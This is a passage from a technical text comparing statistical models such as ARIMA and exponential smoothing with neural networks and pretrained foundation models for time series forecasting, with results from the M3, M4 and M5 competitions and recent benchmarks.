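Some of these rankings depended on Stock and Watson's safeguard of replacing any forecast outside the range of the past data with the average of that data. Swanson and White had used a similar rule in other work and called it an "insanity filter" because it replaces an absurd forecast with an uninformed one.

Such a rule can matter more than the choice of model. If one forecast in 300 misses by 100 standard deviations, it alone adds 33 times the variance of the series to the mean squared error, and the method would rank last even if the other 299 forecasts were excellent.

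In the sunspot simulation, one type of network forecast five years ahead by feeding its own forecasts back in as inputs. In a few runs the forecasts exploded, which raised the overall RMSE to 181 times that of the true model. A filter that replaced implausible forecasts with the last observed value brought this down to 1.5 times. But when the network was trained to predict five years ahead directly, the same filter raised its RMSE from 1.12 to 1.93 times that of the true model. The last value is a poor substitute in a series with an eleven-year cycle, because five years later the cycle is often near its opposite extreme.

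Penalising large weights during training can prevent some of these failures. Teräsvirta and colleagues compared networks built up by successive tests with networks trained by Bayesian regularisation, which uses the data to decide how heavily to penalise large weights. The regularised networks were more accurate at long horizons. Unlike a filter, which corrects only obviously absurd forecasts, a penalty also affects moderately wrong ones.

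### Zhang's hybrid

If a series has both a linear and a nonlinear part, it seems natural to use one method for each. G. Peter Zhang proposed the best-known version in 2003, in *Time series forecasting using a hybrid ARIMA and neural network model*. It assumes that the series is a sum, *y* = *L* + *N*, of a linear part and a nonlinear part. The forecaster fits an ARIMA model, takes its residuals *e*, and trains a network to forecast each residual from earlier ones. The final forecast adds the two:

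$$\hat y_t = \hat L_t + f(e_{t-1}, \dots, e_{t-q})$$

If the ARIMA model forecasts 100 and the network expects it to be 4 too low, the hybrid forecasts 104.

Zhang tested the method on sunspot numbers, the Canadian lynx series and the weekly exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. These are the mean squared errors, with those for the exchange rate multiplied by 100,000:

| Series and test period | ARIMA | Network | Hybrid |
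|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots, 35 years | 217 | 205 | 187 |
| Sunspots, 67 years | 306 | 351 | 280 |
| Lynx (logarithms), 14 years | 0.0205 | 0.0205 | 0.0172 |
| Pound–dollar, 1 month | 3.68 | 2.76 | 2.67 |
| Pound–dollar, 6 months | 5.66 | 5.71 | 5.66 |
| Pound–dollar, 12 months | 4.53 | 4.53 | 4.36 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in every row, though it barely beat ARIMA in the six-month exchange-rate test. The gains on sunspots and lynx are fairly large, and both series have asymmetric cycles that a linear model misses. But the lynx test covers only 14 years, and the one-month exchange-rate test includes only about four weekly forecasts.

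For the exchange rate, Zhang's ARIMA model was a random walk. Its residuals were the weekly changes, so the hybrid was a network trained on differenced data. The hybrid's advantage over the plain network on this series may therefore come from differencing.

### When the combination is worse than its parts

Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested the hybrid on the nine retail and production series described earlier. They trained networks on the residuals of the linear autoregression they had fitted to the differenced data. The table compares the hybrid's average error with the errors of the autoregression and the network on their own.

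| Series | Hybrid against autoregression | Hybrid against network |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | +32% | +16% |
| Hardware | −1% | −29% |
| Clothing | +9% | +2% |
| Furniture | −4% | 0% |
| Bookstores | −11% | +9% |
| Durable goods | 0% | −7% |
| Fuels | −1% | −7% |
| Consumer goods | +1% | −8% |
| Total production | −2% | −22% |

The hybrid was at most about 2 per cent better than the stronger single model on the series where it beat both, and up to 32 per cent worse on those where it lost. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey count five series on which a single model did better, but by these averages there are four, plus a virtual tie for furniture. The comparison also favoured the hybrid, because they reported the network size with the lowest average error.

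The retail result is easy to explain if the autoregression left only noise in the residuals. The best forecast of that noise is zero, so any other forecast adds error, just as any forecast other than the last value does for a random walk. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey plotted the network's predicted residuals against the actual ones for one of the series and found that a forecast of zero would have been closer than the network's predictions.

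The assumption that the series is the sum of the two parts can also fail. Suppose the linear model's forecast needs to be raised by 20 per cent whenever a certain pattern occurs. The correction is 20 when the forecast is 100 and 40 when it is 200. A network whose only inputs are a few past residuals has no information about the level, so it can't calculate the right correction. Taking logarithms would solve the problem here, because it turns multiplication into addition. In other series the nonlinear effect depends on whether the level is above some threshold, and the network then needs the original values as inputs too.

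Fitting the linear model first also shifts its coefficients away from those of the true linear part, because least squares fits them to any part of the nonlinear pattern that a linear function can approximate. The residuals then contain the nonlinear pattern minus its best linear approximation, which may be harder to learn than the original pattern. A network with shortcut connections avoids this problem if all its weights are fitted together.

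The most successful later hybrid, Slawek Smyl's winning entry in the 2018 M4 competition, also fitted its parts jointly. It combined exponential smoothing with a recurrent network. The smoothing formulas tracked each series' level and seasonal pattern, the network forecast the rest, and the model multiplied the two instead of adding them. The entry was close to 10 per cent more accurate than the organisers' benchmark combination of simple methods, although it also benefited from training one network on many series.

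Averaging the forecasts of an ARIMA model and a network is a safer way to combine them. If their errors are *a* and *b*, then

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 \le \frac{a^2+b^2}{2}$$

so the average can never have a larger mean squared error than the worse of the two. Zhang's hybrid has no such guarantee. If both methods have the same mean squared error and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it by 10 per cent. With a correlation of 0.98, which is more likely when both models are nearly linear, the reduction is only 1 per cent. Averaging can still be worse than the better method alone, especially when one of the two is much less accurate.

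## Short series and too many weights

Faraway and Chatfield fitted thirteen networks to the first 132 months of the airline series, from 1949 to 1959, and forecast the twelve months of 1960. They measured passengers in units of 100,000 and added up the squared errors. The "year at once" forecasts used only data through the end of 1959, and each forecast was fed back in as an input. The one-month forecasts used the actual figures as they became available.

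| Model | Weights | Training error | Year at once | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, lags 1–13, 4 hidden units | 61 | 0.26 | 4.12 | 1.12 |
| Network, lags 1–13, 2 hidden units | 31 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.71 |
| Network, lags 1, 2 and 12, 4 hidden units | 21 | 1.91 | 6.82 | 1.03 |
| Network, lags 1, 2 and 12, 2 hidden units | 11 | 2.17 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Network, lags 1, 12 and 13, 1 hidden unit | 6 | 1.18 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
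| Network, lags 1–4, 2 hidden units | 13 | 7.74 | 58.52 | 1.03 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2 | 1.08 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Linear regression, lags 1, 12 and 13 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

The network with 61 weights had by far the lowest training error. But its forecasts for 1960 had an RMSE of about 59,000 passengers a month, compared with 17,000 for the network with 6 weights, 18,000 for ARIMA and 16,000 for the regression. The monthly average that year was 476,000 passengers.

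Linear regression gives an idea of what so many weights should cost. With *p* coefficients, *n* observations and noise variance σ², the expected squared errors on the training data and on new data are about

$$\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac{p}{n}\Big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big)$$

With 6 coefficients and 119 observations, the expected squared error is 0.95σ² in training and 1.05σ² on new data. With 61 coefficients, the training error falls to 0.49σ², which makes the model look twice as good as it should, and the error on new data roughly doubles to 2.07σ². The rough rule from earlier sections, which adds σ²/*T* per weight, gives only 1.51σ² on new data because it assumes that observations far outnumber weights.

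The large network's mean squared error one month ahead was 43 times its training error. ARIMA's error was also higher than in training, by a factor of 4, probably because the errors grow with the level of traffic and 1960 was the busiest year.

The shape of the fitted function partly explains why extra weights can worsen forecasts. Faraway and Chatfield plotted the forecasts of the two networks with lags 1, 2 and 12. The curve for the network with four hidden units bent to follow the training data in the middle of the range, which lowered its forecasts at high passenger numbers, where the 1960 values lay. But extra weights don't always do this. A network with 41 weights and only lags 1 and 12 had a year-ahead error of 0.51, not much worse than ARIMA's.

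### Seven solutions for one network

A local minimum is a set of weights that no small change can improve, although a very different set might fit better. Faraway and Chatfield found seven solutions for their network with lags 1 and 12, with training errors from 2.30 to 2.51. The best fit had a one-month-ahead error of 0.34, while the third- and fourth-best fits had 0.31. Keeping the best fit from 50 random starts is sensible, but it doesn't reliably find the weights that forecast best.

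The weights also change from run to run. In the run printed in Faraway and Chatfield's paper, the output weights of the two hidden units were 31.3 and −15.6, with a training error of 2.310. In a later run of the code, on a web page for the paper, the corresponding weights were 49.6 and −28.3, with an error of 2.302. The two units largely cancel each other, so only their difference matters much. The two runs' forecasts for 1960 never differ by more than about 4,000 passengers, which is less than 1 per cent.

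This makes it risky to choose inputs by their large weights. In the network with 31 weights, the more influential hidden unit had small weights on lags 2 to 11, which correctly suggested dropping them. Faraway and Chatfield suspected from their work on a second series that this was a lucky exception. They knew of no general way to select lags except from the context and what other models had shown about similar data.

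### AIC and BIC

Training error always favours the largest network, so forecasters need a selection criterion. Faraway and Chatfield compared Akaike's (AIC) with a Bayesian one (BIC), where *S* is the training error and lower values are better:

$$AIC = n\ln\frac{S}{n} + 2p, \qquad BIC = n\ln\frac{S}{n} + p + p\ln n$$

Going from 6 weights to 61 lowers the first term by 119 × ln(1.18/0.26), or about 180. AIC adds 2 for each of the 55 extra weights, 110 in all, so the large network has the lower AIC. BIC adds 1 + ln 119, or about 5.8, for each extra weight, 318 in all, so the small network has the lower BIC. Of all thirteen networks, the one with 61 weights had the lowest AIC and the one with 6 had the lowest BIC.

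AIC's penalty is too small here because its derivation assumes many observations per weight. A corrected version, AICc, adds a term that grows quickly as *p* approaches *n*. This term is about 140 for the network with 61 weights and 1 for the network with 6. The network with the lowest AICc has 11 weights and forecast 1960 about as well as the one with the lowest BIC.

Neither criterion includes the parameters an analyst estimates before fitting the network. In one experiment, Faraway and Chatfield took logarithms, subtracted a straight line and twelve monthly averages, and fitted a network with 13 weights to the remainder. The network's BIC was −550, slightly lower, and therefore better, than ARIMA's −546. Counting the line and the averages as 14 more parameters raises the network's BIC to −468. This adjusted figure is the better guide, since the network's year-ahead error was 0.66 and ARIMA's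 was 0.39.

### Wrong lags and a longer test

The worst forecasts in the table came from a fairly small network with the wrong inputs. It used lags 1 to 4, which contain little information about the time of year. Its error one month ahead was only 1.03, because last month's figure is a reasonable guide to this month's. The error rose to 58.52, or an RMSE of about 221,000 passengers, when the network had to forecast a full year using its own forecasts as inputs.

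Differencing did not make this choice of lags work. Faraway and Chatfield took logarithms, applied ordinary and seasonal differencing, and fitted a network with lags 1 to 4 to the result. Its year-ahead error was 4.35, compared with 2.16 for forecasting zero for every differenced value without a model.

The lags are again the likely reason. The usual ARIMA model for this series has one ordinary and one seasonal moving-average coefficient, which imply correlations in the differenced data at lags 1, 11, 12 and 13. The network received only lag 1. Small errors in the forecast changes also accumulate when the forecaster sums the changes to recover the level. The result is therefore weak evidence against differencing, but it shows that a network still needs well-chosen lags when the data are differenced. Taking logarithms had also removed most of the nonlinearity, so a network had little left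 to model.

In the 1960 test, several networks were slightly ahead of ARIMA. Faraway and Chatfield then started the test six months earlier, fitting the models to 126 months and forecasting 18. When the models forecast all 18 months at once, ARIMA's error was 0.61. The best of the nine networks they tried had an error of 1.33, and the one that BIC chose had 2.59. The error of a network with lags 1, 2, 12 and 13 and two hidden units rose from 0.37 in the first test to 18.10 in the second. More than twelve months ahead, the value at lag 12 is itself a forecast, so errors build up faster.

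One test year is therefore weak evidence, because twelve forecasts made from the same starting month tend to be too high or too low together, and their errors carry much less information than twelve independent errors would. BIC had already ranked ARIMA above every network on the raw data, and the longer test produced the same ranking.

### Short series of company earnings

*Neural network forecasting of quarterly accounting earnings* (Callen, Kwan and colleagues, 1996) compared a neural network with three small linear models that accounting researchers already used. The comparison covered the earnings of 296 companies on the New York Stock Exchange, with 89 observations for each, so its results are harder to dismiss than those from a single series.

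The network had significantly larger errors than the Brown-Rozeff and Griffin-Watts models but significantly smaller errors than the Foster model. Callen and colleagues concluded that networks are not necessarily better even when the data are financial, seasonal and nonlinear.

All three linear models use seasonal differencing. Foster's model adds a drift and one autoregressive coefficient, and the Brown-Rozeff model has the same autoregressive coefficient plus a seasonal moving-average one. That single moving-average coefficient was enough to turn a linear model that lost to the network into one that beat it. To imitate it, the network would have needed more extra lags than 89 observations could easily support.

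### The M3 study of 2018

The best-known case against neural networks on short series uses monthly data from the M3 competition. In *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues (2010) had already tested eight machine-learning methods on about a thousand of these series, with 63 to 108 months for training. They ranked the methods against each other but included no statistical methods.

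In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos used the same 1,045 series and added eight statistical methods and two recurrent networks. They held back the last 18 months of each series. In the table, the training error is the mean squared error as a percentage of the squared mean of the series, and the other columns are MASE.

| Method | Training error | One month ahead | Average over 18 months |
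|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic | 2.30 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Naive forecast, seasonally adjusted | 3.66 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| Feedforward network | 2.11 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Feedforward network with weight penalty | 2.11 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Simple recurrent network | 1.98 | 0.54 | not tested |
| LSTM | 1.84 | 0.72 | not tested |

All four networks fitted the training data better than ARIMA but produced worse forecasts. The LSTM had the closest fit in the table and the worst one-month forecasts.

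This is unsurprising given the sizes of the networks. The feedforward network used up to five lags, and its number of hidden units was twice the number of lags plus one. With five lags, it had 11 hidden units and 78 weights, and the shortest series left only 58 months of data for fitting them. The LSTM had about 200 weights or more. Makridakis and colleagues chose the number of lags by cross-validation (testing on parts of the training data left out in turn), but had no rule for stopping the training early. They too blamed overfitting, and noted that ARIMA's selection criterion protects against it.

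Makridakis and colleagues chose the data preparation based on how it affected the feedforward network's errors in the test months, then applied it to the other machine-learning methods. This favoured the networks, but the feedforward network still lost.

They also tried a network with a separate output for each of the 18 months, which Tang and Fishwick had suggested might help at long horizons. Its average MASE was 1.08, compared with 0.96 for the network that fed its forecasts back in. A network with five lags, 11 hidden units and 18 outputs has 282 weights, and there are fewer complete examples to fit them on. On series this short, the extra weights seem to have hurt accuracy more than feeding errors back did.

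Makridakis and colleagues warned that their result might depend on the length of the series and that machine-learning methods could train better on much longer series.

### The reply about sample size

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested that possibility in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* using learning curves, which plot accuracy against the amount of training data. They took 90 series of 1,000 observations each, refitted every method as the training sample grew, and ranked the methods by error at each size. Because the same series supply both the short and long samples, differences between kinds of series can't explain a change in the ranking.

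With very small samples, the statistical methods forecast more accurately than the machine-learning methods, as in the 2018 study. The gap narrowed as the samples grew, and the machine-learning methods eventually did better in one-step-ahead forecasts. Cerqueira and colleagues concluded that the 2018 result holds only for extremely small samples. This is consistent with the break-even calculation in the previous section, by which the M3 series are too short for all but the strongest nonlinear patterns.

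However, the reply shows less than its title suggests. None of its machine-learning methods was a neural network. They included random forests, Gaussian processes and regression splines, which don't overfit the way neural networks do. When the methods forecast several steps ahead, machine learning only matched the statistical methods, and ARIMA ranked best. Much business data also falls short of a thousand observations, which would take 83 years to collect in a monthly series.

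In *A comparative study of deep learning and ensemble learning* (2025), deep networks forecast 30 days of hourly road traffic (720 steps). They became less accurate when the training data shrank from 20 months to 12, and considerably less accurate at six months. XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, still did well with a single month.

The number of observations alone is a poor guide to whether a series is long enough. Six months of hourly data contains over 4,000 observations, but each training example for these networks consisted of 30 days of input and 30 days of output, so only three examples fit without overlapping. A network can train on overlapping examples, but they share most of their data.

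### Penalties and averages

A weight penalty lets a forecaster keep a large network without paying the full price of its weights. For their Bayesian neural network, Ahmed and colleagues minimised

$$J = \alpha E_D + (1-\alpha)E_W$$

where *E*_D is the sum of squared forecast errors and *E*_W the sum of squared weights. The method estimates α from the data. A weight now has to reduce the errors by enough to justify its size. Without good evidence of a bend, small input weights also keep the network close to a linear model.

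In the ridge regression example from the section on correlated inputs, the model learned 91 per cent of the effect in one direction and 20 per cent in the other. The sum, 1.11, is the effective number of coefficients, compared with an actual number of 2. In a network with 61 weights, the effective number can be far below 61 because the data contain little information about most directions.

On the M3 series, the penalty reduced the network's MASE from 0.55 to 0.53 for forecasts one month ahead, a quarter of the way to ARIMA's 0.47. Over 18 months, it closed a little under half of the gap. But in the 2010 study, the penalised network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, with a symmetric percentage error of about 8.6 per cent compared with 8.3 per cent for the ordinary network. This measure divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. A penalty limits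 the harm from surplus weights, but how much it helps depends on the software and settings.

Averaging deals with a different part of the problem, the dependence on random starting weights. If *K* networks make forecasts *f*ₖ with average *f̄*, and the actual value is *y*, then

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus the variance of those forecasts. Suppose three networks forecast 96, 100 and 110, so their average is 102 and their variance is 34.7. If the actual value is 100, averaging reduces the squared error from 38.7 to 4. If the actual value is 120, averaging reduces the squared error by the same amount, from 358.7 to 324. Averaging removes only the error due to disagreement among the networks, so any error they all share remains.

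This explains why the benefit of averaging varies so much. The two airline runs with different output weights disagreed by at most 4,000 passengers, while their typical error was about 17,000, so averaging them would reduce the squared error by little more than 1 per cent. Makridakis and colleagues trained 100 networks for each M3 series, but taking the mean, median or mode of their forecasts brought negligible gains. All 100 networks had learned from the same few years of data, including the noise. Averaging is more useful when an occasional fit goes badly wrong, as in Marquez's outlier experiments.

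### Weights learned elsewhere

A network with many weights can still suit short series if it learns those weights from other data. *Statistical, machine learning and deep learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) extended the 2018 study with newer deep networks. Combinations of these networks did better than most statistical and machine-learning methods on the M3 data, especially on monthly series and at long horizons. The series were as short as before, but each network now learned from many of them together.

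*The Simulacrum* (2026) does the same with artificial data. It trains networks on series simulated from exponential smoothing models and compares them with maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such a model to one series. On series of 16, 32 and 64 observations, the networks forecast better than maximum likelihood once they were trained on enough simulated examples. They needed more examples for longer series, and more for a model with three parameters than for one with a single parameter.

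When the network is pretrained, the argument about length favours the network instead, because only the classical model has to learn everything from the short series. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with about 330 million weights that Google released in August 2026. They simulated nine kinds of series with 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, 200 series for each combination, and forecast the next 12 values. These series could not have been in the model's training data.

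On seasonal ARIMA data with only two years of monthly observations, the automatic ARIMA procedure never chose a seasonal model, and its MASE was 2.28, against 1.32 for TimesFM-3. With four years or more, ARIMA found the seasonal pattern and its errors were 21 to 24 per cent lower than TimesFM-3's. But only ARIMA was given the length of the seasonal cycle. Repeating the value from a year earlier also beat TimesFM-3 on these series at every length.

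Having to choose the order of an ARIMA model from little data adds to its error. On three nonseasonal ARIMA processes with 24 observations, Ebrahim and colleagues found that automatic selection raised the error by 10 to 14 per cent compared with knowing the right order. When given the right order, ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases, across four processes, including a seasonal one, and four series lengths. Forecasters don't know the right order in practice, so much of ARIMA's weakness in small samples comes from model selection.

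Results on real data are more mixed. Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much training data classical methods need to overtake pretrained networks on 30 datasets. The classical methods never overtook them on 16 datasets, needed at most 5 per cent of the data on 6, and needed between 20 and 100 per cent on the other 8. On a quarterly M3 series with 26 training observations, the best pretrained model had a MASE of 0.28 and ARIMA had 0.56. On a monthly M3 series with 49, ARIMA had 0.60 and the best pretrained model had 2.06. Both series were averages of many M3 series, so they are probably smoother than a company's own data.

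These curves do not isolate the effect of series length. The pretrained models could always use the recent history as input, however little training data the classical methods received. ARIMA and exponential smoothing were fitted to at most the latest 200 training observations, so they could not benefit from longer series. Jerome and Simon also capped the seasonal period at 24, which gave ARIMA the wrong cycle for weekly influenza data with a yearly pattern.

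The same problem appeared again when Jerome and Simon trained the pretrained networks further on each dataset with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. When they used all the training data, the models became more than 5 per cent better than the originals on 3 datasets and more than 5 per cent worse on 11. The largest increases in error were on short series. On a weekly series with 227 training observations, the error rose by 52 per cent.

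## Networks trained on many series at once

The feedforward networks in the 2018 M3 study had up to 78 weights each, and the shortest series provided 58 months of data for fitting them. Fitting one set of 78 weights to all 1,045 series would have provided more than 60,000 months of data, or over 750 per weight, without making any series longer. A model that shares its weights across series is called a global model, while a local model, such as an ordinary ARIMA model, is fitted to a single series.

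To train a global network, the forecaster cuts every series into windows of past values, pairs each window with the value that followed it, and rescales the pairs so that large series don't dominate. The pairs from all the series form one training set. The trained network forecasts each series only from its own past, so unlike a multivariate model, it doesn't use, for example, one product's sales to predict another's.

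Sharing weights reduces accuracy if the series behave differently and the model can't distinguish them. Suppose half the series follow the φ model with φ = 0.8 and half with φ = 0.2, all rescaled to a variance of 1. A linear model with one lag, fitted to all of them, has a coefficient of 0.5. Its squared error is 25 per cent above the minimum on the first half and 9 per cent above it on the second, however many series there are. A nonlinear network with a window of 100 values can do better because it can in effect estimate φ from how alike neighbouring values are, which is much more so when φ is 0.8. Its squared error would be about 1 per cent above the minimum, the same as for a local model fitted to 100 observations.

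### Why one model can fit different series

Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) that a single function can reproduce the forecasts of any set of local models, even if the series have nothing in common. A local method turns a history into a forecast, so one function can assign to each history the forecast its local model would have made. Identical histories cause no conflict because the local method would also have given them the same forecast.

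Like the universal approximation theorem, this proves only that the function exists, and it assumes that the function receives the whole history. Two series may have the same last 12 values but differ earlier. A global model that receives only those 12 values must give both series the same forecast, while their local models may give different ones. A global model therefore needs a longer memory than the local models it replaces, which usually means more weights.

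Montero-Manso and Hyndman also worked out how much complexity a global model can afford. Take *K* independent series with *N* effective observations each, and scale the errors to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new data satisfies

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log C + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

where *E*ᵢₙ is the training error and *C* is the number of different fits the method could have chosen for the whole collection. With local models, *C* is a product with one factor per series. Its logarithm grows in proportion to *K*, which cancels the *K* below, so adding series doesn't tighten the bound. With a global model *C* stays fixed and the last term shrinks. By this measure, a thousand autoregressions with two lags each are as complex as one autoregression with 2,000 lags.

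This is a worst-case bound, and a method with a better bound can still forecast worse. Sales of related products also tend to fall together in a recession, so a thousand such series contain less information than a thousand independent ones. For any one series alone, the local model has the better bound.

The experiments mostly support the argument. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted one linear autoregression to all 617 monthly series from the first M-competition, without specifying that the data were monthly. With about 25 lags, it forecast better than exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA, whose models used about 1,600 coefficients in total. Increasing the number of lags from 12 to 13 reduced the global model's error by almost 30 per cent, probably because lags 1, 12 and 13 together can imitate the double differencing of the airline model. These are test errors for every possible number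 of lags, so a forecaster who had to choose the number beforehand might gain less.

On the M3 monthly series, the global linear model was much less accurate than the local methods. A network with five hidden layers nearly matched them but did not beat ARIMA. The hardest test used a single model for all 100,000 series of the fourth M-competition (M4), which ranged from hourly to yearly data. The global models had only 12 lags because some series were very short.

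| Method | MASE, one step ahead |
|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA, one model per series | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing, one model per series | 0.764 |
| One linear autoregression for all series | 0.928 |
| One network for all series | 0.815 |
| One network for each frequency | 0.763 |
| One network for all series, given the frequency and other features | 0.760 |

With so mixed a collection, a network needed some information about the type of series to draw level with ARIMA.

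The series in a collection don't have to be alike for a shared model to work. Montero-Manso and Hyndman divided the M4 monthly series at random into ten groups and fitted a separate linear model to each group, which improved the forecasts. Because a random group is as varied as the whole collection, the benefit must have come from the extra coefficients. They also found that local models, each fitted to one series, fitted the training data better than global models, fitted to many, but lost more accuracy on new data. The networks overfitted in the 2018 study, but thousands of separately fitted ARIMA models also overfit.

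### Smyl's hybrid in the M4 competition

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won the 2018 M4 competition with the hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent network introduced in the section on nonlinear structure. For monthly data, the hybrid works as follows.

1. Each series has its own level *l* and seasonal factors *s*, which two smoothing formulas update at every step:

$$l_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\gamma)\,s_t$$

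2. The program takes a window of recent values, divides them by the latest level and by their seasonal factors, and takes logarithms. Series of any size and seasonal pattern now look similar.
3. An LSTM network, whose weights all the monthly series share, turns the window into 18 outputs *z*, one for each month ahead.
4. The forecast multiplies the parts back together:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = l_t\, s_{t+h}\, e^{z_h}$$

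If the level is 200, the factor for December is 1.2 and the network's output is 0.05, the forecast is 200 × 1.2 × 1.051 ≈ 252. Training adjusts the network using the errors on all the series, and at the same time adjusts each series' α, γ and starting seasonal factors using only that series' errors. Only the few numbers that describe level and season therefore have to be estimated separately for each series, while the network learns from the whole collection how trends usually continue.

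The organisers ranked entries by the overall weighted average (OWA), the mean of two error measures, MASE and a symmetric percentage error, each divided by the same measure for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Smyl's entry scored 0.821, compared with 0.898 for the benchmark combination of three exponential smoothing methods and 0.903 for automatic ARIMA. ARIMA came around twentieth of 61 methods, but it also contributed to several entries that finished above it, since 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The runner-up combined standard methods using weights that a machine-learning model had learned from many series, so it was partly global too.

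None of the six M4 entries that used only machine learning beat the benchmark combination, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. In 2019 Boris Oreshkin and colleagues trained N-BEATS, a deep network with no smoothing formulas, on the M4 series. They averaged the forecasts of many such networks and reported errors about 3 per cent below Smyl's. The test values were public by then, so the result is less secure than one from the competition itself. It still suggests that the pure entries of 2018 failed because of how their builders designed and trained them, although many people had taken the failure as proof that a network needs a statistical model beside it.

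A global model does not have to be a neural network. Montero-Manso and Hyndman fitted a single autoregression, with 12 lags and their squares, to the 23,000 yearly M4 series. The model used 24 coefficients for the entire collection, and its MASE of 3.01 would have ranked second in the competition.

### Gradient-boosted trees in M5

In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast 28 days of daily Walmart sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store, and for totals by store, state and category. Besides past sales, they had data on prices, holidays and other events. Most of the leading entries used LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program like XGBoost, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of those before it. The forecaster puts all the series into one large table, with past sales, prices and calendar information as columns, and fits the trees to all the rows.

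The winner, YeonJun In, averaged several sets of LightGBM models and had an error about 22 per cent below that of the best benchmark, an exponential smoothing method. The second-placed entry used N-BEATS, a neural network, to adjust its LightGBM forecasts, and the third averaged 43 recurrent networks.

M5 is strong evidence that global models work well on large collections of related series with useful outside information. It is weaker evidence that trees are better than networks, because many more entrants used LightGBM, a tree method that is quick to train and easy to adapt. The contest also suited trees because daily sales of a grocery item rarely climb for years. A tree can only return values close to those in its training data, so it has the same trouble with a lasting trend as a network with bounded hidden units.

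Broader tests since then have given mixed results. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared tree models and neural networks on 100 forecasting tasks, with each model trained separately on each dataset. For point forecasts, the tree program CatBoost had an average error 24 per cent lower than the seasonal naive forecast, and the best of these networks had an error 21 per cent lower. For forecasts of the whole range of outcomes, the same network's error was 32 per cent lower and CatBoost's was 23 per cent lower.

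### How a pretrained model makes a forecast

Smyl's network still had to train on the series it would forecast. A pretrained model forecasts a new series from its history without changing any weights, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. As in the φ example, the network has to infer from the window what kind of series it is forecasting.

The main families are Chronos from Amazon, TimesFM from Google, Moirai from Salesforce, Toto from Datadog and TiRex from the Austrian company NXAI. Most are transformers, the type of network behind language models, but TiRex is recurrent. According to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), Google trained its latest model on more than a trillion real and artificial time points. The real data include Wikipedia page views and Google search trends. Artificial series can supply patterns that are rare in public data, such as certain combinations of trend, cycle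 and sudden shift.

The model first rescales the input, usually with some form of reversible instance normalisation. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *$t_0$*, describe a typical recent version. It measures how many standard deviations *u* a value lies above or below the mean, using only data up to the time of the forecast, and then replaces *u* by its inverse hyperbolic sine:

$$\ln\left(u+\sqrt{u^2+1}\right)$$

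This function is nearly linear for small values and grows like a logarithm for large ones. A value one standard deviation above the mean becomes 0.88, one that is 10 above becomes 3.0, and one that is 100 above becomes 5.3. A single spike therefore can't dominate the other values in the window the way an outlier did in Marquez's networks.

TimesFM-3 then groups the values into patches of 32 and processes each patch as a unit. Earlier versions forecast one patch at a time and fed each forecast back in as input, so errors could build up. TimesFM-3 forecasts the whole period at once. The 18-output network in the M3 study worked similarly and did worse, but it had only a few years of data to fit its 282 weights.

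Most current models output quantiles instead of a single number. TimesFM-3 gives nine, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. To learn quantile *q*, a network minimises a penalty of 2*q* times the error when the forecast is too low and 2(1 − *q*) times the error when it is too high. For the 90th percentile, the penalty is 18 for a forecast that is 10 too low and 2 for one that is 10 too high, so the average penalty is lowest when nine outcomes in ten fall below the forecast. Unlike ARIMA's usual intervals, this method does not assume normal errors or constant variance. However, the quantiles apply to each period separately, and adding them does not give the quantile of the total. If twelve independent months each have a standard deviation of 10, their 90th percentiles lie 12.8 above the mean and sum to 154 above it, but the 90th percentile of the year's total is only 44 above its mean. The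 first version of Toto generated complete sample paths, which can be summed across periods.

### Scores on public benchmarks

Two benchmarks dominate the current rankings. GIFT-Eval (2024) has 97 tasks from 55 datasets and a separate pretraining collection. Fev-bench has 100 tasks from 96 datasets, and 46 of the tasks include outside information such as prices or weather. It reports a skill score, the average percentage by which a method's error is lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. The average is geometric, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out.

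Shchur and colleagues published these scores, along with the median computing time for 100 series:

| Method | Skill, point forecasts | Skill, quantiles | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5 | 47.3 | 0.8 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2 | 42.2 | 1.9 |
| TiRex | 30.0 | 42.6 | 0.2 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 27.2 | 39.3 | 0.4 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 26.5 | 38.9 | 0.3 |
| Statistical ensemble | 16.4 | 20.7 | 147 |
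| Automatic ARIMA | 11.6 | 21.3 | 20 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.3 | −26.8 | 3.5 |
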